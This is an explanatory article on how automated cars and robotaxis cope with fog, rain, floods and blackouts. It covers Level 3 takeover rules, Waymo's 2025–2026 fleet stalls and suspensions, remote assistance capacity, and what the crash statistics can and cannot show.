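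The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". When the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must make the request early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation gives bad weather and missing lane markings as examples of unplanned events.

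The system has to keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over, though it may slow down. It must intensify the signal within four seconds. A United Nations amendment to the regulation also requires any film or game on the car's own displays to stop. The rule does not cover a phone in the driver's hand, which Zhang and colleagues found to be one of the largest causes of delay.

If the person does not take over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. In a severe failure, it can start the manoeuvre immediately. The car switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually braking at no more than 4 m/s². The system also has to brake or swerve if a collision is imminent, including while it waits for the person to take over.

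At 130 km/h, a car that holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 520 metres to stop. On packed snow the tyres can provide only about half that braking, so the distance grows to almost 700 metres. Both are far longer than the visibility in fog, so the 10-second rule protects people only if the system can still detect obstacles after requesting a takeover, or if it slows down while it waits for the driver.

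The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The system looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the controls. It must warn the driver if fewer than two kinds of sign have confirmed availability in the last 30 seconds, and it must request a takeover at most 15 seconds later. The check only tests whether the driver is awake and able to respond, so a person absorbed in a film can pass it without knowing what is happening on the road.

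### The Level 3 cars themselves

Carmakers have mostly avoided the problem of fog by preventing their systems from operating in difficult conditions. Mercedes' Drive Pilot can't engage in rain or at night, according to *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh* on the news aggregator Particle.news. It worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany and 60 km/h in the United States, Carscoops reports. Unlike Drive Pilot, BMW's Level 3 system, introduced in Germany in 2024 for speeds up to 60 km/h, can be used in the dark.

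Such limits reduce the number of difficult handovers but don't eliminate them. A driver who switches the system on in dry weather may still run into rain, and the system then has to detect it and hand over control as the road gets wet. At 60 km/h, though, 100 metres of visibility gives the driver six seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds at 100 km/h.

Mercedes paused Drive Pilot "for now" in January 2026, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). Drive Pilot had been the only eyes-off system for private cars in America, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, so buyers of new cars there were left with only driver assistance. Level 3 projects continue elsewhere.

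A Mercedes spokesperson gave commercial reasons, saying that the benefit to customers was narrow and the development cost high, Particle.news reports. These reasons are not evidence that handovers had proved dangerous. Mercedes is still working on conditional automation and plans a later system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), according to WardsAuto. At that speed, 100 metres of visibility would give a person only 2.8 seconds to react.

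### The hardest moment and the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator gets less practice and has to monitor a machine that rarely goes wrong, which people do badly. The operator then has to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when the job takes the most skill.

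In fog, the system hands over control because it can't see enough, and the person looks up into the same fog. They may be worse equipped than the car, since they have no radar. They have also missed the last few minutes of driving, when they would have noticed the traffic slowing or felt the road become slippery.

Fairly good evidence supports the part of the argument about attention. In earlier simulator experiments by Merat and colleagues, people looked at the centre of the road less as the level of automation rose, and did other things more, such as watching a DVD. They paid more attention when traffic became heavy, but performed worse when they had to resume control because of an incident ahead. In the 2026 study, people supervising a Level 2 system reacted late, which also supports this part of the argument.

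The evidence for skill loss is weaker, because a simulator session lasts an hour or two and driving skills would fade over months or years. The effect also depends on which driving the system takes over. Suppose someone drives 15,000 km a year, including 300 km in fog. If the car drives 12,000 km but does not operate in fog, its owner still drives all 300 km in fog and loses practice only in easier conditions. If a later version handles everything except the densest fog, the owner may be left with 10 km a year, all of it in conditions that would be hard even for a practised driver. Better systems could therefore make the remaining handovers more difficult, although there would be fewer of them.

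Supporters of conditional automation can reply that the car need not hand over control suddenly to an unprepared driver. A driver-facing camera can detect closed eyes, a turned head or a phone in the hand. Liang and colleagues consider physical readiness and visual attention the best-established signals for predicting takeover time. A system that monitors both could send an earlier takeover request to a driver who is holding a phone, or tell the driver to put it down when fog is forecast.

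A car that monitors the driver also has to respond correctly when they look away. In Merat and colleagues' experiment, the automation switched off because the driver was looking away, which gave people control when they were least ready for it. Around half of them had learned by the third time to keep their eyes on the road, which suggests that monitoring can change habits. But it would be much safer to get the driver's attention before handing over control. A camera also can't tell whether someone facing the road has understood what is on it.

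Early warning can give people time to prepare to take over. *When there is no rush to take over* describes a simulator experiment with 32 drivers that split the takeover request into information, then a warning, then a command. The researchers designed this sequence for motorway exits, which a car can predict from its map. The same approach could work for sunset, a low sun or rain visible on weather radar, and in those cases Bainbridge's problem looks manageable.

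Handing control back is much less likely to work when the car meets a patch of fog behind a hill or a cloud of dust from a field. The car may have only two or three seconds' notice, and driver monitoring can't extend that. The system must then be able to slow down, keep detecting obstacles and stop by itself if necessary. If a Level 3 car can do all that reliably, its passengers depend on the person in the driver's seat only to continue the trip, not to prevent a crash. If it can't, its makers should keep it off roads where sudden fog or dust is likely, or limit it to speeds at which a slow response can still prevent a crash.

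## What a vehicle without a driver does instead

A robotaxi in thickening fog can slow down, take another route, ask a person elsewhere for advice, or stop safely and, if necessary, wait for staff to collect it. Its operator can also decide not to send it out. Most of these options work well for one car on an ordinary day, but much less well when a thousand cars need them in the same storm.

### Slowing down or going round

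Slowing down is usually the right first response, because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports that the company's cars adjust their speed, acceleration and braking when they detect lower traction. In a flood, such as the one in San Antonio, slowing down is not enough.

A car can take another route if it learns of the flood early enough to turn off. Waymo describes each vehicle as a "mobile weather station" that shares its data with the other cars in the city, so if one car finds a flooded street, the others could avoid it. The detour has to be passable, though, and a storm tends to flood several low streets at once. Cars that get the same report and use the same routing software may also crowd into the same side street.

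### Remote assistance and remote driving

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that automated vehicles generally stop and request remote assistance when they cannot work out what to do. A person then looks at the camera images and might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car still drives itself, so it will brake for a pedestrian who steps into the suggested path. If the answer is delayed by a few seconds, the car stays stopped until it arrives.

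In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car, so a delay affects control of it. For example, the pictures and commands might together take 0.3 seconds to travel, and the connection might sometimes drop out for two seconds.

| Speed | Distance travelled during a 0.3 s delay | Distance travelled during a 2 s dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 0.4 m | 2.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 28 m |
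| 110 km/h | 9.2 m | 61 m |

The delay in remote driving adds to the person's own reaction time. It also makes steering harder, because the person is correcting a position that the car has already left and may overcorrect. Losing the connection is worse, because nobody is steering. Remote driving therefore cannot replace the car's ability to make a safe stop by itself. It doesn't help much in fog either, because the remote driver gets the same foggy pictures. It makes most sense for moving a stuck car out of the way at walking pace.

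Gizmodo's *Waymo Released a Revealing Postmortem on Its San Francisco Blackout Meltdown* interprets Waymo's account of a December 2025 power cut as still ruling out remote drivers. In November 2026, a Waymo carrying Amy Gutiérrez stopped at a flooded junction in San Francisco. After half an hour of failed attempts, staff remotely manoeuvred the car into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The article doesn't make clear whether staff steered the car or approved a path that it then drove.

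### When every car needs advice at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire blacked out about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers. A spokesperson also blamed poor local connectivity, according to Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*.

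Such a service can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 1,000 cars share 10 assistants, and each request takes a minute to answer, so the team can handle 600 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car makes one request every five hours, or 200 an hour across the fleet, and few cars have to wait.

Suppose that in a blackout each car needs advice after every 12 minutes of driving. The assistants can still answer only 600 requests an hour, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer about once every 100 minutes. It drives for 12 of those minutes and is stuck for the other 88 or so. Doubling the number of assistants would cut that to about 38 minutes, and avoiding a backlog would take about 77 assistants.

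Reducing the number of requests is therefore much more effective than hiring a few more people. Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so that they can get through dark junctions with less help. This should work for power cuts, but a flooded junction may still need a person's judgement.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculates about other causes of the delays: the cars may have rejected the assistants' suggestions, or the company may have managed the queue of requests badly. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. The order of the answers matters then, because advice to the second car in a line is useless until the first has moved.

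### Safe stops in bad places

A car may not always be able to stop safely, because safety depends on where it stops and how long it stays there.

If a car stops in its lane on a wet motorway, in fog with 60 metres of visibility, a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react can avoid hitting it only if travelling at about 60 km/h or less. If the car keeps moving at 30 km/h, the driver behind only has to slow to 30 km/h, and can do so in time from speeds up to about 90 km/h. Each 1 km/h of speed the car keeps raises the speed from which the driver behind can avoid a collision by 1 km/h.

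The car can usually keep moving safely at low speed. Even if its sensors could detect obstacles only 10 metres ahead, it could stop for them on wet asphalt from about 26 km/h. It is therefore normally better for the car to creep to the next exit or lay-by with its hazard lights on than to stop in the lane. Stopping in the lane makes sense only if the sensors can detect almost nothing, or if the brakes or steering have failed.

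The longer a driverless car stays stopped in a bad position, the more traffic it affects. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that a robotaxi stall takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. In a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, 200 drivers would have to avoid the stopped car in that time.

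At a flooded junction, the car should stop before the water, but the flood may still reach it. If the water rises by 5 cm every 10 minutes and help takes 20 minutes to arrive, a spot that was dry can be under 10 cm of water by then. Engadget describes a Waymo that idled in the middle of a San Francisco road during the November flooding and told its rider to stay inside. Staying inside is sensible in traffic but could become dangerous as water rises.

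The stopped car may also block the only passable lane. Infobae reports that one Waymo stopped in the shallowest lane of a flooded street and cut off traffic. The shallow water probably made that lane the best place for the car to stop, but it also made it the lane other drivers most needed.

Emergency routes are harder still, because a stopped car can do serious harm there even when there is no risk of a crash. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymos hindered emergency services during the December blackout. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

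California has legislation on how automated vehicles must deal with first responders and with electronic boundaries around emergency scenes. These boundaries can keep other cars out, but they don't move a car that has already stopped inside and is waiting for advice.

Smith wants SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stop. He argues that a robotaxi may be Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. That label is debatable, since a Waymo never asks its passengers to take over. Smith is more convincing on the practical point that a car hasn't brought itself to safety if it regularly needs another person to finish its stop.

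When advice fails, someone has to go to the car. During the blackout, staff had to retrieve Waymos manually at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two. Recovery crews have to get through the same blocked streets as everyone else. GSMinfo reports that Austin police have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo to make it contact support. City officials told the March 2026 hearing that clearing the cars was not their job, and Waymo accepted that first responders should concentrate on emergencies.

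### The suspensions of 2026

Waymo's most drastic response to bad weather is to stop operating. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that in May 2026, after the San Antonio flood and the recall, Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because its cars had trouble avoiding flooded streets. The Atlanta pause came after Waymo issued a software update, according to Engadget.

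On Wednesday 18 November, a storm dropped 58.7 mm of rain on central San Francisco, almost the city's average for the whole month. The water was up to three feet (90 cm) deep in places, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Waymo said it had monitored the storm for hours beforehand and reduced the number of cars in service. Mayor Daniel Lurie said at least five still got stuck on flooded streets.

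Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., when cars were already blocking traffic. *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, an article in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal, reports that service resumed the next morning after the rain had eased.

Nobody appears to have been hurt, and the cars mostly blocked roads instead of floating away, perhaps because the changes after San Antonio had made them more cautious. But one car sat disabled in a flooded section of Bayshore Boulevard, so it's not clear that they all stopped before reaching the water.

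Waymo next suspended its Bay Area service ahead of a storm, at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November. It cited severe storm forecasts, exceptionally high "king tides" and official safety advice, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had discussed the forecast with the company for several days and were asking people to avoid non-essential travel.

By then, the forecast rain and wind were milder than the mayor had first warned. But the tides flooded parts of the city, and on 24 November San Francisco had its highest November water levels in more than 40 years, as The Straits Times' *‘King tide’ waves batter California coast, soaking San Francisco* (2026) reports. So the pause was not an obvious overreaction, even though holiday traffic mostly avoided serious disruption.

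Waymo said it would resume service gradually as the weather improved over the following days, but gave no date. The mayor said on 25 November that the worst of the tides was over. Nobody has yet publicly confirmed that the service has restarted.

The two November suspensions were separate from an order by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The order became public on 17 November. It had taken effect on 11 November, a week before the storm, according to *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

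On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on US 101. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo says neither incident caused a collision or an injury. It has since stopped carrying passengers on any freeway.

The order is evidence that Waymo's driverless cars handled roadworks and police operations badly, but not that they can't drive in rain. Because the cars can no longer use freeways, they can't take one to get round flooded streets in a storm, and they don't currently drive through fog at freeway speeds.

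### One storm, one fleet

Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis gets stuck once in 1,000 days on average. If the failures are independent, about one car gets stuck each day, and a team that can recover 10 cars an hour needs six minutes to deal with it. If the failures all happen in a single annual storm, 365 cars get stuck on one day, and the same team needs a day and a half. The yearly failure rate is the same in both cases, so a city can't tell from it whether cars will get stuck one at a time or hundreds at once.

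Failures in a real robotaxi fleet are partly linked because the cars share software, maps, assistants and often a mobile network. If the software treats 15 cm of water as impassable, every car will stop at 15 cm. Shared software also means that one good update can correct the whole fleet.

Many human drivers stall in floods during the same storm, but each decides separately what to do. One turns round early, another follows a bus through the shallow part, and a third drives into deep water and has to climb out. Their mistakes are often more dangerous than a robotaxi's unnecessary stop, but they rarely all make the same mistake at once.

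Stopped cars also block one another, so disruption grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Rodney Brooks, the founder of iRobot, told Lightsource that drivers would go round a single stalled Waymo, but several stuck at a busy junction could cause serious problems.

The December blackout is the best-documented fleet-wide failure, although weather didn't cause it. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 Waymos stalled. GSMinfo reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. One car can stop several times, so fewer cars may have been involved than SFCTA's wording suggests. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on those calls.

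Waymo paused the service that Saturday evening and restarted it on Sunday, according to Reuters' *Waymo resumes San Francisco service after power outage pause* (2025). It told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to the depots in waves to avoid adding them all to the traffic at once. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure", not a software failure. That seems a fair description of the backlog, though the cars needed so much confirmation because of a design choice.

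Waymo told the hearing in March that it had since adjusted the driving system, trained its hotline staff and begun to sort problems by urgency. It declined to say how many cars each remote assistant covers or how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

The same kind of failure happened again on 4 July 2026, without a blackout or a storm. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and some lost battery power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A severe storm could flood streets, knock out traffic lights and weaken the phone signal at once.

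### What driverless services handle now

Waymo says its driverless cars handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. These claims come without crash rates for each condition, but they are plausible. *Waymo Briefly Sidelines Test Vehicles Due to Fog*, in The Truth About Cars, reports that dense fog once stopped some of the company's test cars in San Francisco, and Waymo now runs a commercial service in the same foggy city. The suspensions show that being able to drive in rain doesn't mean being able to handle every flood it causes.

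By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, including in upstate New York, northern Michigan and the Sierra Nevada. Those miles are useful for training and testing, but they are far too few to measure the rate of serious crashes, because human drivers typically cover millions of miles between crashes that cause serious injury.

Waymo also says its software can tell snow, slush, ice and normal road apart, though it has published no error rates. It opened its Denver service to the public in September 2026, but the Los Angeles Times reported in November that it was still testing in snow. Unless Waymo finishes those tests soon, Denver riders can expect service pauses this winter.

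There is little independent evidence. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo vehicles cause no injuries, but that result combines all weather conditions. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while disrupting emergency responses.

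According to Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, Waymo tells a California regulator where its cars stop and for how long, but has had much of that information redacted. Hatlestad campaigns for a climate group and is openly critical of robotaxis, but the complaint is reasonable, because without the data outsiders cannot work out how often rain leads to a blocked lane.

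Driverless trucks operate within narrower limits. Aurora, a leading developer, began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025, only by day and in good weather. It added night driving later that year and was working on driving in rain. Night driving probably came first because rain affects both the sensors and the tyres' grip.

In *Driverless 18‑wheelers are on a few highways*, Shannon Roberts (2026), an engineer who studies transport safety, writes that fully automated trucks can drive on an interstate "in good weather without human intervention". She still counts variable weather and road conditions among the major problems truck makers have to solve, and she expects automated trucks and human drivers to work together for quite some time.

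The safe stop is also harder for a truck, which needs a wide shoulder. A long trailer that sticks out into a foggy lane is a serious hazard. American rules require the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning triangles behind it. A driverless truck has no one to do this, so developers have asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

### The case for not driving

Pausing service may be the safest choice in bad weather. A Waymo blog post (2019) repeats a father's advice to his children not to drive on ice, and cites a federal estimate that weather contributes to 21 per cent of crashes in the United States each year. Many people drive in storms because they have to get to work, whereas Waymo can cancel every trip at once.

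Whether a pause makes people safer depends on what the passengers do instead. Let r be the crash risk of a robotaxi trip in the storm, h the risk of the same trip with a human driver, and s the share of passengers who switch to a human-driven car. If the others stay at home, the pause reduces the total risk when:

r > s × h

If 40 per cent of passengers switch to human drivers, pausing is safer unless the robotaxi has less than 40 per cent of the human driver's risk in that storm. Nobody has published this risk ratio for a flood. The formula leaves out the ambulances that stalled robotaxis might block, and counting them would strengthen the case for pausing. On 23 November, the city was also asking people not to travel, which probably reduced the share who switched.

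A pause in service works best when it starts early, because cars need time to finish their trips and return to a depot. If that takes an hour, the operator needs to decide at least an hour before the streets flood. Forecasts make this possible for a large storm, but cars will still be on the road when a sudden cloudburst or a burst water main floods a street.

The argument for pausing also weakens as more people rely on the service. Smith and fellow legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that account for mass dependence on automated vehicles. San Francisco can manage for a day without robotaxis because most people have other ways to travel, but a city whose residents had given up their own cars would need them in an evacuation.

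## Whether people will have to drive for decades

When Waymo suspends service in a storm, some passengers still have to get home, and a few will drive. Many people expect this to continue for a long time. Roads will keep wearing out and snow will keep falling, so it seems that most adults will need a driving licence for decades.

"Have to drive" can mean several things, though, and people often use evidence for one of them to argue for another.

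| What people would have to do | Where they do it now | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise the car | Driver assistance | A system that copes with its own failures |
| Be ready to take over | Conditional automation | A car that can always reach a safe stop by itself |
| Help from elsewhere | Driverless services | Cars that can resolve unusual scenes alone |
| Drive the trips that services decline | Wherever a service does not run, or has paused | Wider operating conditions, or another way to travel |

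In its ordinary sense, the claim that people will have to drive for decades is about the trips that automated services decline. A Tesla owner's duty to watch the road is poor evidence of how long people will need to drive, because the duty would remain even if every robotaxi drove perfectly through fog. Remote assistants may have jobs for decades, but that isn't evidence for the claim either, since they don't drive.

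### The argument and its premises

The argument from roads and weather runs as follows:

1. Worn roads and bad weather will persist for decades.
2. Automated systems will stay below the required standard in those conditions.
3. A person must drive the affected trips, because it is not acceptable to delay them, make them slowly or break them off.

Therefore, people will have to drive for decades.

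All three premises have to hold for the same trips. Suppose 10 per cent of a person's trips involve bad weather or bad roads, automated cars can't manage 30 per cent of those, and 25 per cent of the trips they can't manage are too urgent to wait. The person then has to drive on 0.75 per cent of all trips, or about 7.5 out of 1,000. If the figures are 20, 60 and 50 per cent instead, the person has to drive on 60 trips out of 1,000. These percentages are invented, but moderate disagreement about each premise can lead to an eightfold difference in the result.

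The "required standard" also needs a definition. It could be the crash rate of human drivers in the same conditions, or a fixed level of risk that applies in any weather. People crash more on snow too, so they might also fail a fixed standard, in which case nobody should make the trip.

### Will the roads stay bad?

People will almost certainly have to drive for decades. In 2025, the American Society of Civil Engineers rated about two-fifths of major US roads as poor or mediocre. Roughly a third of American public road mileage is unpaved and has no lane lines. The asphalt industry's 2025 survey of councils in England and Wales put the repair backlog on local roads at about £17 billion and the average interval between resurfacings at 93 years. Both groups would gain from higher spending, but the gap is too large for lobbying to explain. If a road surface lasts 20 years, a council has to renew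 5 per cent of its network each year to keep up, but an interval of 93 years means it renews only about 1 per cent.

Spending on roads can't do much about the weather. About 70 per cent of American roads are in regions that get more than five inches (13 cm) of snow in an average year, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Ploughing and salting clear snow sooner, but many minor roads aren't ploughed for a day or more.

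The premise is therefore true, but it treats worn roads and bad weather as one problem. A potholed street stays potholed for years, so a driverless fleet can record the holes and slow down for them. Driving a broken 200-metre stretch at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h adds about 10 seconds. The lane-marking tests suggested that faded paint matters less to a car with a good map. A storm lasts hours and hits different streets each time, so a map helps much less. Road maintenance data therefore support the part of the argument about worn roads, which matters least to driverless cars.

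### Crashes in rain and at dusk

The best-known comparison by weather and light is *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). Abdel-Aty and Ding collected 2,100 crashes of vehicles with some automation and about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles in California.

The main analysis matched each of 548 Californian crashes of Level 4 vehicles with five crashes of human-driven vehicles on the same kind of road, at the same place or nearby, and controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. A statistical model then estimated which features set the Level 4 crash apart from the other five. An odds ratio above 1 means a feature was more typical of Level 4 crashes.

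| Condition | Share of all 2,100 automated-vehicle crashes | Share of human-driven crashes | Odds ratio, matched Level 4 crashes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 11% | 5% | 0.34 | 0.20–0.58 |
| Dawn or dusk | 3.5% | 4.9% | 5.25 | 2.55–10.79 |

The simple shares and the odds ratios lead to opposite conclusions. For rain, much of the conflict arises because the 2,100 crashes combine two kinds of system. Of these crashes, 1,001 involved Level 2 driver assistance, for which Abdel-Aty and Ding report a rain figure 13.65 per cent higher than for Level 4. If they mean percentage points, about 18 per cent of the Level 2 crashes and 4.5 per cent of the Level 4 crashes happened in rain. The Level 4 share is close to the 5 per cent for human drivers.

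The matched model leaves out Level 2, so its results don't have this problem. But people sometimes drive Level 4 test vehicles by hand, as they did in 72 per cent of the rear-end crashes in which a Level 4 vehicle ran into a human-driven one. The steps Abdel-Aty and Ding list for selecting the matched crashes don't include removing those in which a person was driving the Level 4 vehicle.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the paper. In 2024, Courthouse News used the simple shares and reported that rain "troubled" automated vehicles. Housel (2026), in *Self-driving cars*, used the matched result and wrote that automated vehicles outperform people in the rain, but described all 2,100 vehicles as "self-driven". Ding told Courthouse News that automated vehicles are so far designed "to assist drivers, not replace them entirely". This is true of the Level 2 cars in the data but not of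 robotaxis that run with an empty driver's seat.

Neither conclusion about rain follows, because the odds ratio does not measure risk per mile. Ignoring the matching, it is made up as follows:

odds ratio = [(a₁ × m₁) ÷ (a₂ × m₂)] ÷ [(h₁ × n₁) ÷ (h₂ × n₂)]

Here a₁ and a₂ are the automated vehicles' crashes per mile at dusk and at other times, and m₁ and m₂ are the miles they drive in those periods. For human drivers, h replaces a and n replaces m.

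Suppose automated vehicles crash three times per million miles at dusk and once at other times, while human drivers crash six times at dusk and four times otherwise. Automated vehicles then crash half as often as people at dusk. But if both groups drive the same share of their miles at dusk, the odds ratio is (3 ÷ 1) ÷ (6 ÷ 4) = 2, which could be misread as showing that automated vehicles do badly at dusk.

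Differences in mileage can distort the odds ratio just as easily. If dusk has no effect on either group's crash rate, but automated vehicles drive 20 per cent of their miles at dusk and people drive 5 per cent of theirs, the odds ratio for dusk is still about 4.8. Controlling for the time of day reduces this distortion but can't remove it, because the researchers matched crashes with crashes and had no mileage for dusk or rain.

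Abdel-Aty and Ding write that they wanted to compare the characteristics of crashes, "rather than comparing accidents and non-accidents". But in their abstract they go further and say the automated vehicles' crashes "occur more frequently" at dawn or dusk. The estimate also probably depends on a small number of such crashes, about 19 if they made up 3.5 per cent of the 548 matched crashes.

A low sun impairs cameras, so the dusk result is worth investigating further. But the dusk and rain results don't establish that driverless cars are five times as dangerous as people at dusk or three times as safe in rain.

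### Crash rates with mileage

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate a crash rate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 64 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles with no driver, and their crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same cities, with freeways excluded. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the study some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless vehicles can be safer than human drivers.

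Teoh and colleagues, who work for the insurers' institute IIHS, also sorted the crashes by road surface and light. Two of the 64 Waymo crashes (3.1 per cent) happened on wet roads, compared with 4.9 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. In darkness, the shares were 41 per cent for Waymo and 27 per cent for human drivers. The researchers warn that these percentages do not show relative risk, because neither group's mileage is available by condition. They also counted dawn and dusk as light, so their data can't be used to check the result from California.

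Still, it is possible to work out how different the mileage would have to be to change the picture:

rate ratio in the dark = overall rate ratio × (Waymo's share of crashes in the dark ÷ humans' share) × (humans' share of miles in the dark ÷ Waymo's share)

Waymo's overall crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate. Accounting for the share of each group's crashes that happened in the dark raises the ratio to 0.49, if both drove the same share of their miles in the dark. The two rates in the dark would be equal only if people drove about twice as large a share of their miles in the dark as Waymo does. That is unlikely, because a ride service that runs around the clock probably drives more at night than the average motorist. So Waymo's cars were very probably safer than human drivers on dark city streets.

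The same calculation for wet roads gives 0.20, but it depends on just two crashes, and nearly half of the 64 happened in Phoenix, where it seldom rains. None of these figures covers deep snow or thick fog.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, another Waymo team, are closing part of the gap. *Do time of day and day of week matter* uses traffic counts from the data company Inrix to estimate how far people drive at different hours. Researchers could combine counts like these with weather records to estimate miles driven in rain or fog. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require mileage reports by month, place and type of supervision, but their list doesn't include weather.

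Crash types give some indirect evidence about grip and lane-keeping, because a car that slides off an icy bend, or loses track of its lane and hits a barrier, usually has a single-vehicle crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types between vehicles with no driver on board and human-driven ones from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for the driverless vehicles as for the human-driven ones, depending on which crashes he counted. The language model he used to sort the written crash reports tended to label too many crashes as single-vehicle, so its errors can't explain the low share. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85 per cent below the human rate.

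If driverless cars often lost traction or drifted out of their lane, these crashes should be common. But the cars mostly drove on slow city streets in mild climates, so they had few chances to slide off an icy bend.

Bad weather also causes few of the crashes that human drivers have. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) cites an analysis of 1,183 crashes from the early 1990s. Driving errors, such as inattention or misjudging a gap, were the main cause of about 75 per cent of them, slippery surfaces of about 8 per cent, and poor visibility of almost none. A driverless car could therefore be worse than people on ice and still crash less often over a whole year, but that would be a poor reason to send it out on ice.

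### Weak evidence about driver assistance

Crash records for driver assistance are even harder to interpret, because the share of crashes that happen in bad weather varies so much between sources. In *Applying MambaAttention, TabPFN, and TabTransformers to Classify SAE Automation Levels in Crashes* (2025), 4.5 per cent of the crashes classed as "partial automation" happened in rain, compared with about 18 per cent of Abdel-Aty and Ding's Level 2 crashes. Local climate and reporting practices could explain this fourfold difference even if the cars were no different.

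*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) links driver assistance with wet roads. Among crashes that involved driver assistance and where the report noted no unusual road conditions, 68 per cent happened on a wet surface, 6.6 times the share in the whole group. But the same calculation for another entry in the paper's table implies that only about 18 per cent of the group's crashes happened in daylight. Either the group was very unusual or many reports left the lighting field blank, and either way the link with wet roads could come from how people filled in the forms.

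Another collection, *SAVeD* (2025), draws on videos from social media. In it, cars with driver assistance were more often at fault in rain, in snow and on unlit roads. However, people tend to post dramatic videos, so the collection may overrepresent slides on snow compared with scraped bumpers.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that incident reports are useful for spotting safety problems, but that comparing risks requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. An NHTSA staff presentation of the agency's crash data, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), includes the caution that "no safety claims are being made".

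### Why disengagements don't settle it

Before robotaxis had driven enough miles for crash statistics, many people judged progress by disengagements, which occur when automated driving ends during testing and a safety driver takes control. California has required companies to report them since 2014. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

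The number of disengagements depends heavily on the conditions in which a company tests. Suppose one company has 10 disengagements in 99,000 miles of clear weather and another 10 in 1,000 miles of fog. A second company has 10 in 100,000 miles, all in clear weather. The second appears twice as good overall. But the two perform almost equally well in clear weather, and only the first has learned anything about driving in fog.

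The number of reported disengagements also depends on what each company counts. From 2014 to 2018, companies in California reported 159,840. Khan and colleagues cite an analysis that left out about 147,000 of these, all from two companies, because the descriptions were too uniform to be useful.

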